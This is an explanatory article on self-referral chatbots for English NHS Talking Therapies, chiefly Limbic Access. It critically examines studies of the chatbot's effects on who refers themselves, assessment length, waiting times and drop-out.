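# Self-referral chatbots for mental health and primary care: stigma, access and safety

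## What a self-referral chatbot does and what it replaces

Self-referral means asking a health service for care directly, without a referral from a doctor. A self-referral chatbot is a conversational program that collects the information a health service needs before accepting someone as a patient, or directs them to a suitable service. People can use these chatbots at any hour on a website or in a phone app, typing or tapping their answers. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) calls chatbots and online referral forms "digital front doors", its term for online tools through which people first enter a service.

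Much of the research concerns NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, which was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*, services received 1.81 million referrals that year and completed about 670,000 courses of treatment. People can refer themselves or be referred by a community organisation, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor), a hospital or a specialist mental health team.

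### Self-referral before the chatbots

Self-referral is something of an exception in British medicine. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009), an evaluation of the two pilot services that preceded the national programme, points out that GPs have controlled access to specialist treatment since 1948. One pilot, in Doncaster, took 96% of its patients from GPs. The other, in the ethnically mixed London borough of Newham, opened to self-referral in early 2007 to see whether different people would come. By the last three months of the evaluation, 42% of its referrals were self-referrals.

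Self-referrers differed somewhat from patients referred by GPs. Black patients made up 22.2% of the 203 self-referrals and 15.9% of the 688 GP referrals. Among self-referrers, 13% were diagnosed with social phobia and 8% with obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 3% for each among GP patients. The two groups were about equally ill on arrival, so self-referral had not brought in large numbers of people who hardly needed the service.

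The ethnic difference is based on small numbers. About 45 of the 203 self-referrers were Black, compared with the 32 or so expected if they had matched the GP patients. A gap that size would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The social phobia result is more reliable and easier to explain, since people who dread talking to strangers in authority have an obvious reason to put off seeing a GP. The government approved self-referral for the national programme based on the Newham comparison.

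*How equitable are psychological therapy services in South East London now?* (Brown, Ferner and colleagues, 2014) compared people entering the service in Southwark, another London borough, in 2009 and 2010 with 196 residents whom a household survey had identified as having a probable mental disorder. This is a better comparison than one with the general population because it shows how patients differed from people who needed care. White people made up 62% of the survey group, 75% of GP referrals and 62% of self-referrals. The corresponding figures for Black African people were 13%, 5% and 11%. On the whole, the people who referred themselves resembled the people in need, although unemployed people were heavily over-represented among them and ethnicity was missing for more than a third of GP referrals.

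That picture did not hold up in later and much larger data. Harwood, Rhead and colleagues (2023), in *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, studied 85,800 people referred to services in four South London boroughs, Southwark among them, between 2013 and 2016. By then 40.3% of people were referring themselves. The researchers expected ethnic minority groups to favour self-referral over the GP route more than White British people did. For several groups they found the reverse. Relative to White British people, the odds of self-referral were 0.67 for Black African people, 0.65 for Asian people and 0.80 for people of mixed ethnicity. (To make 0.67 concrete: if White British people split evenly between the two routes, about 40 in 100 Black African people would refer themselves and 60 would come through a GP.)

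Ethnicity was missing for 18.5% of the sample. When the team used census figures to help fill the gaps, three more groups appeared less likely to self-refer: Black Other, White Other and Other. These three results are less reliable because they did not appear in the analysis of complete records. Neither analysis found lower odds of self-referral among Black Caribbean people.

We can only guess why the direction changed. Newham was promoting something new, and its staff spoke several languages. A few years later self-referral was routine, and a routine website may suit people who already know how to use the health service. *Effectiveness of General Practitioner Referral Versus Self-Referral Pathways*, a 2025 study of online therapy, notes a general concern that self-referral mainly attracts younger, well-educated women, but says this concern is underexplored. Allowing people to refer themselves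 does not by itself even out who comes. The practical details of how they do it probably matter, and a chatbot changes those details.

### From the website to the first appointment

Dana, an invented example, is 29 and works in a lettings office. She has dreaded meetings and phone calls for years and slept badly since the spring, but has never told her GP. At eleven at night she opens the website of her local Talking Therapies service, and a chat window appears.

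Her route follows two papers' descriptions of Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot that many English services use. The papers are *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) and *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026). Employees of the company that sells the chatbot wrote most of both papers.

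The chatbot first checks eligibility, including age and location. Criteria differ slightly between services. Livewell Southwest's *Welcome to NHS Plymouth Talking Therapies*, for example, limits the service to people aged 16 or over who have a Plymouth GP and are not receiving care from another mental health service, and excludes anyone at high current risk of suicide or serious self-harm. If Dana lived outside the area, the chatbot would direct her elsewhere before she had spent twenty minutes answering questions about her mood.

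She then gives her contact details and some facts about herself, such as her ethnicity. This is enough for a referral, and the chatbot lets her either send it now or first add clinical information for the person who will assess her. Rollwage and colleagues report that about 97% of people choose to add the clinical information.

The clinical part includes two short standard questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions on depression and a score from 0 to 27, with 10 or more counting as clinically significant. The GAD-7 has seven questions on anxiety and a score from 0 to 21, with a threshold of 8. Dana scores 13 and 7, which suggests that she is depressed but not especially anxious. That is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the GAD-7 often misses social anxiety when people avoid the situations that frighten them. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018)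 warns assessors about this in its March 2024 update. Dana has also described her trouble in her own words, and because her main problem is still unclear, the software adds a questionnaire on social anxiety.

One PHQ-9 question concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. Dana reports such thoughts on several days and says she has no plan to act on them. If she had indicated suicidal intent, the chatbot would have immediately directed her to emergency services and sent the service a crisis alert. Because she did not, at some services she can go on to pick an assessment time from the calendar.

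Her answers go into the service's electronic record as a report. The report gives her risk level first, followed by the main and secondary problems that the software infers, what she hopes to get from treatment, the conditions on which she scores above threshold, the problem she considers her main one, and the questionnaire scores. It ends with her contact details.

A clinician reads this and talks to Dana, typically for 30 to 45 minutes. NHS England requires this conversation for every patient. The clinician works out what keeps the problem going, asks about debt, housing, relationships and medication, agrees a safety plan with her and settles on a problem descriptor, the diagnostic label that determines her treatment. Dana would probably start with guided self-help if the descriptor is less severe depression, but should go straight to individual cognitive behavioural therapy if it is social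 anxiety disorder.

For that reason the manual also forbids anyone to assign the label before the clinician's assessment is complete. A report that names a likely problem near the top complies with the rule, but the clinician then meets Dana with a suggestion already in mind, which helps when the suggestion is right.

### The older routes

Without the chatbot, Dana might have seen her GP, who would have written a letter or told her how to refer herself. GPs can slow people down, but *A pre-treatment comparison of referral pathways to guided ICBT*, a 2026 study, also describes them as "gate openers" who steer patients to the right treatment. Some people would never reach that treatment without a GP. Dana, who avoids such conversations, might not have gone to her GP at all.

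Dana could have telephoned instead. At one service near Manchester, senior practitioners screen each referral and then arrange a call of 20 to 30 minutes, according to GMMH's *Trafford Talking Therapies Criteria* (2023). The call covers the questionnaires, medication, drug and alcohol use, risk, the main problem and the patient's goals. Dana covered much of this with the chatbot. But some people find it hard to make the first contact. In *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm*, a survey of patients, respondents described struggling with bookings and paperwork when exhausted and unwell.

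She could instead have filled in a web form, which, like the chatbot, is available all night and lets her avoid talking to someone. But a fixed form shows everyone the same questions, so it would not have responded to a puzzling GAD-7 score.

The routes also differ in how much information reaches the clinician. Mircea and colleagues say that patients from the older routes usually arrive with basic administrative details, a few lines of free text and little standardised information on symptoms or risk. They have an interest in saying so, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, gives a similar account in *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (2024). It describes staff copying and pasting details by hand, and assessors spending appointment time collecting information again because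 it was poor the first time. The chatbot therefore replaces the form, the intake call and some of the typing, but not the clinician's assessment.

### Kinds of tool

Dana's chatbot handles intake for a single service. The Digital Referral Assistant from the company Wysa does the same job, but the local service accepts or rejects the referral before the person goes through the detailed questions, with self-care exercises along the way.

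A chatbot that performs triage across several services has a harder task, because it must sort people by how urgently they need care and what kind, and choose among several destinations. AskFirst, a British app, checks symptoms and directs people to various kinds of care, including Talking Therapies. The triage tool in the NHS App is another example. In Canada, Noble, Zamani and colleagues built MIRA, which does not diagnose but points health workers and their families to suitable programmes from a library vetted by experts (*Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot*, 2022).

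People also consult general chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, note that young people already use them for mental health support. A general chatbot may well tell Dana to contact Talking Therapies, but in an ordinary conversation it sends no referral, and no clinician receives a report.

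All of these tools can work in quite different ways, so readers can learn little from the phrase "AI chatbot" about what a tool can get wrong. A scripted chatbot follows fixed rules, usually a decision tree, so its makers can read every possible reply before anyone uses it. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, composes its own replies. It copes much better with rambling or oddly worded answers, but nobody can check all its replies in advance. Many tools fall between these two types. For MIRA, Noble and colleagues wrote about 200 questions that users might ask and sorted them by what the user wants. MIRA uses language processing to match a person's words to one of those aims, then gives a reply that people with experience of mental illness have reviewed. Limbic Access uses machine learning to estimate a likely diagnosis and choose the next questionnaire, but the wording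 of the PHQ-9 is the same for everybody.

It also matters whether a tool only gathers information or decides where a person goes. Officially, the Talking Therapies chatbots only gather information. NICE's *Committee discussion* on these products states that the technology makes no clinical judgement independently of the healthcare professional. In practice, such tools can also help decide what care a person gets. An eligibility check turns some people away, and the provider that Rollwage and colleagues studied used the chatbot's information to decide how long an assessment each patient should get. NICE also reports that in some areas digital tools let people start digital therapy without a clinician's assessment, against the manual's rules. A triage chatbot is designed to decide on a disposition, which is a recommended course of action such as self-care, a routine appointment or the emergency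 department.

### Measuring triage

A disposition can under-triage a case, rating it as less urgent than it is, or over-triage it, rating it as more urgent. A woman who plans to kill herself this week is under-triaged if she is placed in the ordinary queue. Sending a man to the emergency department would be over-triage if his depression brings passing thoughts of death but he has no plan or intent. NHS England regards such thoughts as a common part of depression that does not automatically rule out Talking Therapies.

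Researchers report the accuracy of yes-or-no tests as sensitivity, the share of true cases a test catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Harwood and colleagues give the PHQ-9 a sensitivity of 88% for major depression when a score of 10 or more counts as positive. Its specificity is also 88%. At that threshold, the test misses 12 of every 100 people who have major depression and wrongly flags 12 of every 100 who don't. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms.

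Crisis detection is harder when crises are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot, 10 of them are in crisis, and its crisis check has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (invented figures). It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so staff receive 108 alerts, of which 9 are real. If staff tire of false alarms and stop responding quickly, the check's high sensitivity does much less to help people in crisis.

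### What supporters claim and critics fear

One benefit supporters claim is less stigma. Some people avoid care because they fear being labelled "mentally ill", a behaviour known as label avoidance. A chatbot lets them describe their symptoms without anyone watching. Noble and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients are more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a machine than to a person.

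The other claimed benefit is access. Dana can use the chatbot at eleven at night, when she finally feels able to ask, without a GP appointment first. Self-referral has reached people outside the usual channels even without software. *How can we successfully recruit depressed people?* describes recruitment to a trial of a brief treatment for depression. All the participants had referred themselves, and a quarter had never consulted their GP. Chatbots are said to reach even more such people.

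One of critics' main fears is that a chatbot will miss a crisis. The person may not disclose it, may describe it in words the program doesn't recognise, or may truthfully answer "no" to the standard question one evening when the answer would be different on another. Human services have the same difficulty. NHS England says that four out of five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. It therefore tells clinicians to make a safety plan with every patient and never to base decisions on standard risk questions alone. However, a clinician on the phone may hear that something is wrong and keep asking.

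The second fear is misdirected referral, in which the person ends up in the wrong service or in none. Patients who spoke to NICE raised this fear and also worried that software might influence their treatment before any clinician had assessed them. The harm from a misdirected referral goes beyond the time spent on a form. One patient in *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm* felt untreatable after many failed referrals, and the one that finally succeeded took about seven months to lead to a first assessment.

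## Limbic Access in 28 English therapy services: who referred themselves

The claim that chatbots bring in people who would otherwise stay away relies heavily on one large study. It compared 14 Talking Therapies services that had added Limbic Access, the chatbot on Dana's route, with 14 that had not. The first version, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023), was a preprint, released before peer review. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2024. Five of the six authors were employees and shareholders of Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, and the sixth was its paid consultant.

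Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. The rise was larger among Asian and Black people, and much larger among non-binary people. This makes it an obvious study to cite for the view that stigma stops people from asking a human for help.

### Choosing the comparison services

The referral figures came from public statistics that cover every Talking Therapies service, so the company did not have to collect them. For each service with the chatbot, the researchers compared the last quarter before launch with the first quarter after it. Services launched at different times, and the quarters probably fell between October 2020 and March 2022, according to the outside assessors in NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather information for assessments* (2025).

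The researchers then paired each chatbot service with a service that had no chatbot but had received a similar number of referrals before the launch. For a service that launched the chatbot in July 2021, for example, they compared referral totals from April to June and picked the closest match. They considered only services with a web form, since that was the older referral route most like a chatbot. (The preprint describes matching on "two" measures but names only one, the number of referrals.) For the published article, they ran further checks by matching services on recovery rates, waiting times and the demographic mix of their referrals.

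This is a sensible design for a study that could not assign the chatbot at random. It compared each service with its partner over the same months, so a seasonal dip or a national campaign would affect both and largely cancel out. This mattered because the study period included the pandemic and a national drive to get more people into the programme.

It also helps that the researchers counted all referrals, including those from GPs. If Dana had used the chatbot instead of telephoning, the total would have stayed the same. The chatbot could add to the total only by bringing in people who would otherwise have come later or not at all. The researchers also repeated the analysis on self-referrals alone, to make sure that a rise in GP referrals had not caused the result.

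### The growth in referrals

The totals appear in *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review of the article on The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research. The chatbot services received 30,690 referrals in the quarter before launch and 36,070 in the quarter after. Referrals to their partner services rose from 30,425 to 32,240. The study's 129,400 "patients" are, strictly speaking, these referrals.

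The totals do not give 15%. The chatbot services gained 5,380 referrals, which is 17.5% of the 30,690 they started with. Dividing by the later total of 36,070 does give 15%, so the preprint probably used that total. The partners' gain of 1,815 comes to 6% with either total. The preprint's breakdown by sex points to the same error, since referrals rose by 18% among women and 16% among men, which is hard to reconcile with 15% overall.

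By the paper's figures, the chatbot services grew by 9 percentage points more than their partners. The usual way of calculating growth gives a gap of 11.6 points. If the paper's method is a mistake, it works against the company by making the gap look smaller.

Had the chatbot services grown at their partners' rate, they would have received about 32,520 referrals in the first three months after launch. They received about 3,550 more than that. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it brought each service roughly 85 extra referrals a month.

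### Who the additional people were

In the preprint, Habicht and colleagues compared groups within the chatbot services. Referrals rose by 235% among non-binary people, 30% among bisexual people, 19% among gay and lesbian people and 14% among heterosexual people, though the gap between gay and lesbian people and heterosexual people could be due to chance. Referrals from ethnic minorities rose by 31%, compared with 15% for White people. Asian and Black people accounted for that difference. Referrals from people of mixed or "other" ethnicity did not grow clearly faster than those from White people.

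This comparison can't rule out that referrals from a particular group, such as Asian people, were rising everywhere. The published article therefore compares each group with the same group at the partner services. The growth rates below come from The Mental Elf, and the ratios come from the record of NICE's full assessment, published in 2026.

| Group | Referrals before launch, chatbot services (estimate) | Growth, chatbot services | Growth, partner services | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
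|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian British | 1,000 | 39% | 8% | 1.29 (1.16 to 1.42) |
| Black and Black British | 560 | 40% | 4% | 1.35 (1.18 to 1.55) |
| Non-binary | 100 | 179% | −5% | 2.95 (2.07 to 4.21) |

The ratio is in effect one growth factor divided by the other. For Asian people, it is 1.39 divided by 1.08, or 1.29. The counts are estimates derived from the preprint's confidence intervals, which widen as the number of people falls.

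The 179% increase is a rise from about 100 non-binary people to about 280 across 14 services over three months, or about four more people per service per month. All the ethnic minority groups together account for roughly 800 of the 5,380 additional referrals, so most of the growth came from outside the minority groups, even though the minority groups grew faster. Nearly three times as many non-binary people is still an important change for a small group, but when the starting number is this low, a few people can change the percentage a lot.

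Reported growth in referrals among non-binary people fell from 235% in the preprint to 179% in the published article, and growth among ethnic minorities fell from 31% to 29%. The overall totals seem not to have changed, since a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between counts, gives 86.3 on the published totals, the same figure as in the preprint. The results for the larger groups also changed little. The preprint's ratios imply growth of about 39% for Asian people and 43% for Black people, compared with 39% and 40% in the article.

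The revision therefore mainly affected the smallest group, where a few people can change the percentage substantially. Suppose that 335 non-binary people came to the services after the launch. Raising the count from before the launch from 100 to 120, which is 20 more people across 14 services, would lower the growth from 235% to 179%.

Rounding is one possible cause, though this is a guess. All four overall totals are multiples of five, which suggests that the public statistics round their counts. At a service with about seven non-binary referrals in a quarter, rounding to the nearest five can change the count substantially. Both versions show a large rise, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

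A new form can also change how a service records people without bringing in anyone new. Limbic Access collects demographic details during referral. Someone taking a referral by phone may skip the question about gender or assume the answer, and an older form may offer only "male" and "female". After a service switches to the chatbot, some people who would have been recorded as "female" or "unknown" could be recorded as "non-binary", while partner services that kept their old forms would show no change.

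According to the paper, missing or inconsistent data are no concern because every service reports through the same quality-checked national system. But a common reporting system does not ensure that every service asks about gender in the same way. Comparing the share of referrals with no recorded gender before and after launch would help settle this.

Differences in recording seem less likely to explain the rise among Asian and Black people, since services have asked about ethnicity for years, even if many records still lack it. If a chatbot really raises their referrals by a third or more, it reaches some of the groups that ordinary self-referral served poorly in Harwood's South London study.

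*An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary that *Nature Medicine* ran with the article, points to people who lack the skills or means to use the internet, and to people with severe symptoms or little money. The study's breakdown by gender, sexuality and ethnicity cannot show whether the chatbot reached these groups. For example, a service could double its referrals from Asian people and still miss the poorest of them.

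### What 42,332 people wrote

To find out why more people were coming, the researchers looked at comments that users could leave at the end of a referral. Between September 2021 and March 2023, 157,416 people referred themselves through the chatbot, and 29% left a comment. The researchers excluded comments of fewer than ten characters, which left 42,332.

One researcher read a sample of 4,000 comments and noted what people talked about, and the team then agreed on nine themes. Four are positive. In the published version, about 42% of comments said the process was convenient, 27% that it gave the person hope and 10% that it had made them realise they were unwell or needed treatment, a theme labelled "self-realisation". Another 9% welcomed the absence of a human. Two themes are neutral: needing help with a specific condition, and other neutral remarks (about 4% each). In the three negative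 themes, people had expected support sooner, wanted urgent help or complained about other things, and each theme accounted for at most about 1.5% of comments.

The researchers assigned 657 comments to themes by hand, with at least 50 for each theme, and used them to train a classifier that did most of the sorting. A language model turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, a second step shortened the list, and a statistical model estimated the most likely theme. To test the classifier, the researchers repeatedly trained it on most of the 657 comments and tried it on the rest.

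The software's F1 score in the preprint was 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of comments filed under a theme that belong there) and recall (the share of comments belonging to a theme that the software finds), so it is low if either one is low. The 0.64 pools all nine themes. When every comment gets exactly one theme, the pooled F1 equals accuracy, because each misfiled comment counts once against the theme it was put in and once against the theme it belonged to. The software therefore put about 64 in 100 comments under the right theme, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

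If it was equally accurate on the full set, about 15,000 of the 42,332 comments were misclassified. Random errors would mostly blur the differences between groups, which makes any remaining difference more believable. Errors that depend on how people write are more worrying, because they can create a difference where there is none. The comments were also very short, averaging 51 characters according to The Mental Elf. That is eight or nine words, too few to explain much about stigma.

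The study's explanation is based on two differences between groups, and NICE's papers give the counts for both. Of the 813 comments from people from gender minorities, 101 (12.4%) welcomed the absence of a human, compared with 3,642 of 41,063 (8.9%) from men and women. At the rate for men and women, the number would have been 72, so the finding depends on about 29 additional comments. In the preprint, bisexual people also mentioned the absence of a human more often than heterosexual people did.

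The second difference is that Asian and Black people wrote more often about a new awareness of needing treatment, in 380 of 2,499 comments (15.2%) compared with 3,723 of 37,272 (10.0%) for White people. They did not mention the absence of a human any more often than White people did. The authors suggest that the new awareness may reflect reduced stigma, but someone can learn from a questionnaire that they are depressed without having felt any stigma about it.

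Some of the other differences changed between the preprint and the article, although both cover 42,332 comments. In the preprint, Asian and Black people mentioned convenience less often than White people. In the article that difference is gone, but they mentioned hope less often (21.0% against 27.8%). Presumably the team changed how it sorted the comments. The two findings above appear in both versions, though the one about gender minorities is weaker in the article.

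Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the authors' own summary for general readers, attributes the improved diversity mainly to the absence of a human and the new awareness. Sin points out that the web forms at the partner services had no human in them either. Since both routes share this feature, it cannot explain why one of them grew faster.

In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study from North West England, bisexual and gender minority participants preferred self-referral because it was anonymous and let them avoid judgement. This independently supports the idea that judgement puts people off, but, like the earlier evidence, it would favour a web form as much as a chatbot.

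The new awareness is a better candidate, because Limbic Access includes the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, which services had usually left until the first assessment. But people who comment have already opened the website and completed the referral. Learning that her score is high might persuade Dana to finish, but it can't be why she came to the website.

The chatbot also opens by itself on the service's website, whereas people have to look for the web form. Sin thinks it may also support people through a long list of painful questions, so that fewer give up. In a separate experiment on the experience of using it, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the personalised chatbot, an interactive chatbot without AI or a standard web form. The personalised chatbot got the best ratings, but participants only imagined that they were referring themselves, and a pleasant experience may not lead to an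 extra referral. Comparing the chatbot with a web form that opened by itself would separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of being easier to notice.

All the comments came from people who had finished their referral. According to figures the company gave NICE for four services, about a quarter of people who started a referral with the chatbot never submitted it, some because they were ineligible. Anyone who found the chatbot cold, confusing or too long could leave without commenting, so the 89% share of positive comments is weak evidence of how well it suits people in general. Outsiders also can't check how the comments were sorted, because the authors are keeping them private to protect patients. The referral totals are public, and anyone can recalculate them.

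### Whether the chatbot caused the rise

The services chose to adopt Limbic Access, so they may differ from services that didn't. Their managers may be keener on technology, or under pressure to see more patients. They may also have hired staff or advertised in the same months. Habicht and colleagues acknowledge that adopters may be more open to innovation, but note that at none of the services was the chatbot part of a wider digital programme, and that the rise in referrals closely followed each launch. The launch dates also differed, and one outside event could hardly explain increases that began in different quarters. But a leaflet campaign timed to each launch could produce the same pattern, and matching services on past figures cannot remove its effect.

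Matching services on a single quarter of referrals can also make a chatbot look effective when it isn't. Suppose a service normally gets 2,500 referrals a quarter but gets only 2,000 one spring, so its managers buy a chatbot. The researchers match it with a service that always gets about 2,000. By summer the first service is back to 2,500 and its partner is still at 2,000, so the chatbot appears to have raised referrals by 25% when it had no effect. This is called regression to the mean. Nothing suggests that it happened here on any scale, but one quarter of earlier data is too little to rule it out. Plotting two or three years of referrals for both sets of services would show whether the adopters had just had a bad spell or were already growing faster than their partners.

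### Counting patients when services differ

The paper reports that a gap as large as the one it found would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. That figure is the weakest part of its case. It comes from a chi-squared test on the four totals, which is valid only if each of the 129,425 referrals is independent of the others.

Referrals to a therapy service tend to come in clusters. If a GP practice starts handing out the service's leaflet, dozens of referrals may arrive together, and if the service's phone line fails for a fortnight, dozens may be lost together. Sin suggests that non-binary people who liked the chatbot may have told their friends. That would be good for access, but those friends' referrals would not be statistically independent.

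How much this matters depends on how widely each service's referral numbers vary. An average service in the study received about 2,200 referrals in the quarter before launch. If those referrals were independent, chance alone would typically change the total by about 3% from one quarter to the next. Averaging across 14 services in each group would cancel most of this variation, leaving an uncertainty of just over one percentage point in the gap between the groups. The observed gap of 11.6 points is nine or ten times as large, which is why the probability is so small.

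Suppose that local events make a typical service's referrals swing by 10% from quarter to quarter (an invented figure). The uncertainty in the gap is then 10% × √(2/14), or about 3.8 points. The 11.6-point gap is three times as large, which is good evidence of a real difference. But if services typically swing by 20%, the uncertainty is 7.6 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 129,425 referrals help very little in that case, because the uncertainty depends on the number of services, which is only 28.

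The problem can be fixed by calculating how much faster each chatbot service grew than its partner and testing the 14 differences. If 13 of the 14 favoured the chatbot, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If three large services produced the whole effect, it would be important to check what else happened at those three. The authors said they would release the data and code for the referral analysis once a journal had accepted the paper, so others should be able to run this test.

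Results for small groups are even more sensitive to what happens at individual services. Services averaged about seven non-binary referrals each before launch, so a single service in a university city that launched just before the autumn term could account for much of the increase. The confidence intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow. For Asian and Black people, the lower ends are some way above 1, so wider intervals may well still exclude 1, but confirming this would require knowing how much services vary.

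### Attempts to repeat the finding

A replication by an independent team in different services could answer many of these doubts. Assessors working for NICE searched the literature in December 2024 and found only two peer-reviewed studies that compared a tool of this kind with older routes into Talking Therapies. One was this study, and the other was Rollwage and colleagues' study of assessment times, which also came largely from Limbic's staff. The full assessment was published in 2026 but relies on the same search, so it would have missed any later replications.

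Two smaller pieces of evidence in NICE's papers are consistent with the main study. An NHS trust in Surrey reported that self-referrals to its service rose after it introduced Limbic Access. It compared the year to June 2022 with the previous year, which included two national lockdowns, and had no partner service for comparison. Wysa, a rival company, has unpublished early data from one contract in which Asian people submitted referrals at higher rates through its chatbot than by other routes. If further data confirm this, the effect is not unique to Limbic's product.

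The assessors also listed four ongoing studies, each sponsored by a chatbot maker. Their main outcomes include symptoms, waiting times and the length of the assessment, but not the number or mix of referrals, so even good results from all four would not strengthen the finding on access.

### From referral to assessment

Habicht and colleagues checked whether the extra referrals had only made the queue longer. They compared the share of referred people who went on to have an assessment, before and after launch, at both sets of services, and the chatbot made no detectable difference (p = 0.764). For the published article they also compared waiting times and again found no significant difference. If the share of referred people who were assessed held steady while referrals rose, more people were assessed in total.

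This time the authors correctly treated the services as the units, which they had not done in their analysis of referrals. But with only 14 pairs, the test could miss a moderate fall in the share assessed, so a high p-value does not show that nothing changed. Three months is also a short time for a backlog to build up.

The preprint goes further and says that about 14,000 additional patients had "found their way into treatment" thanks to the chatbot. That figure appears to be 9% of the 157,000 people who had used it by then. But the 9 percentage points are the extra growth in a service's total referrals, including those that came by other routes, not a share of chatbot users. A referral is also only a request for treatment, and the national programme completes far fewer courses of treatment than it receives referrals.

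Sin accepts that the chatbot got more people to complete a referral, but asks "to what end?" Human therapists still assess patients and provide most of the treatment, so if their number hasn't grown, extra referrals may only move the bottleneck to a later stage.

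## Limbic Access after the referral: assessment, drop-out and recovery

If therapists' time is the bottleneck, extra referrals help only when each one takes less of that time or leads to better treatment. Most of the evidence on this comes from the 2023 study by Rollwage and colleagues, which followed 64,862 patients between November 2021 and August 2022 at nine Talking Therapies services, all run by Everyturn Mental Health. An earlier pilot of the chatbot included 7,176 patients at a single provider, but the researchers report no results from it, only that it ended successfully.

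In the main study, 21,568 people referred themselves through the chatbot. The other 43,294 came by phone or web form, or through a GP or another primary care service. People were not randomly assigned to these routes, so the study is observational.

The researchers also compared 20,860 chatbot users who answered all the clinical questions with 686 who did not. Both groups had chosen the chatbot, so this comparison is a better test of whether the information itself makes a difference.

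| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes | Chatbot, all clinical questions answered | Chatbot, not all answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 min | 54.4 min | 40.6 min | 52.8 min |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days | 15.0 days | 20.2 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Drop-out | 21.9% | 26.7% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
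| Change of treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reliable recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% | 58.7% | 46.9% |

The chatbot group did better on every outcome. However, the test on assessment length used all 64,862 patients, which suggests that the data leave out anyone who sent a referral but never reached an assessment. About 33,270 of the patients started treatment and about 20,320 finished it.

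### Shorter assessments

Assessments were 12.7 minutes shorter for people who came through the chatbot, partly because they had already entered their demographic details and completed the questionnaires at home. When patients come by another route, clinicians spend about 3.9 minutes collecting those details and 4.6 minutes on questionnaires, according to company figures in NICE's papers.

Limbic attributes the remaining 4.2 minutes to better preparation, helped by extra anxiety questionnaires and a suggested diagnosis. The questionnaires, at least, can't have contributed, because the study used an older version of the chatbot without the software that chooses them, as NICE's assessors note. In 2022, Dana would have completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 but no questionnaire on social anxiety.

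Everyturn used the chatbot's information to book shorter appointments for milder cases, which may account for some of the saving. Patients who telephoned had usually given no scores, so the service may have booked them longer slots to be safe. Rollwage and colleagues don't say whether they measured the conversation or the booked slot. If they measured the slot, the 12.7 minutes partly reflects a booking policy.

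Even so, the time saved in assessments is the study's most believable result. Chatbot users who skipped clinical questions had assessments nearly as long as those of people referred by other routes, so the saving seems to come from the clinical information the chatbot collects rather than from the kind of person who uses it. In a 2022 survey of staff at the Surrey service that adopted Limbic Access, 88% agreed at least partly that it had shortened assessments, and half put the saving at 10 to 15 minutes, similar to the study's estimate.

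Saving 12.7 minutes for each of the 21,568 chatbot users comes to about 4,570 hours, or roughly 50 hours a month at each service, which is perhaps a third of one full-time clinician's hours. Reading the chatbot's report takes just under two minutes, and NICE considers the net saving uncertain.

### Earlier appointments

Chatbot users waited 2.2 days less for an assessment than patients from other routes. Rollwage and colleagues think this is likely because chatbot users could book directly from the service's calendar. They could do so only after answering the clinical questions, because the service needs to know about risk and severity before it can offer the right kind of slot. People who skipped the questions could not book this way and waited 20.2 days, longer than patients from other routes.

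Chatbot users can wait less without the service as a whole becoming faster. If a clinic has 40 assessment slots a week and chatbot users book the earliest ones at midnight, people who phone the next morning get later ones. The chatbot group then has shorter waits, but the average across all patients stays the same. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times across whole services, which fits this explanation, although shorter assessments could eventually create more slots for everyone.

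The wait from referral to treatment was five days shorter. The earlier assessment could account for nearly half of that. The clinical questions made no detectable difference to this wait, probably because it depends mostly on how many therapists are free.

### Drop-out

Rollwage and colleagues counted people as dropping out if they cancelled an appointment and did not rebook. The rate was 4.8 percentage points lower in the chatbot group. People who answered all the clinical questions dropped out about as often as those who didn't, so giving clinicians information early probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that fewer people drop out because a friendly chatbot gives them a good first experience of the service.

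Motivation seems at least as likely an explanation. Dana went looking for help at eleven at night, whereas another patient may have agreed to a referral mainly because a GP suggested it. The comparison group mixes patients referred by GPs with people who referred themselves by phone or web form. Comparing chatbot users only with those self-referrers would have removed much of this problem.

The researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between patients. Chatbot users were slightly less ill, judging by the "step", or intensity of treatment, clinicians had assigned them (an average of 1.5 against 1.69). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for step in every analysis and, for drop-out, for waiting and assessment times as well.

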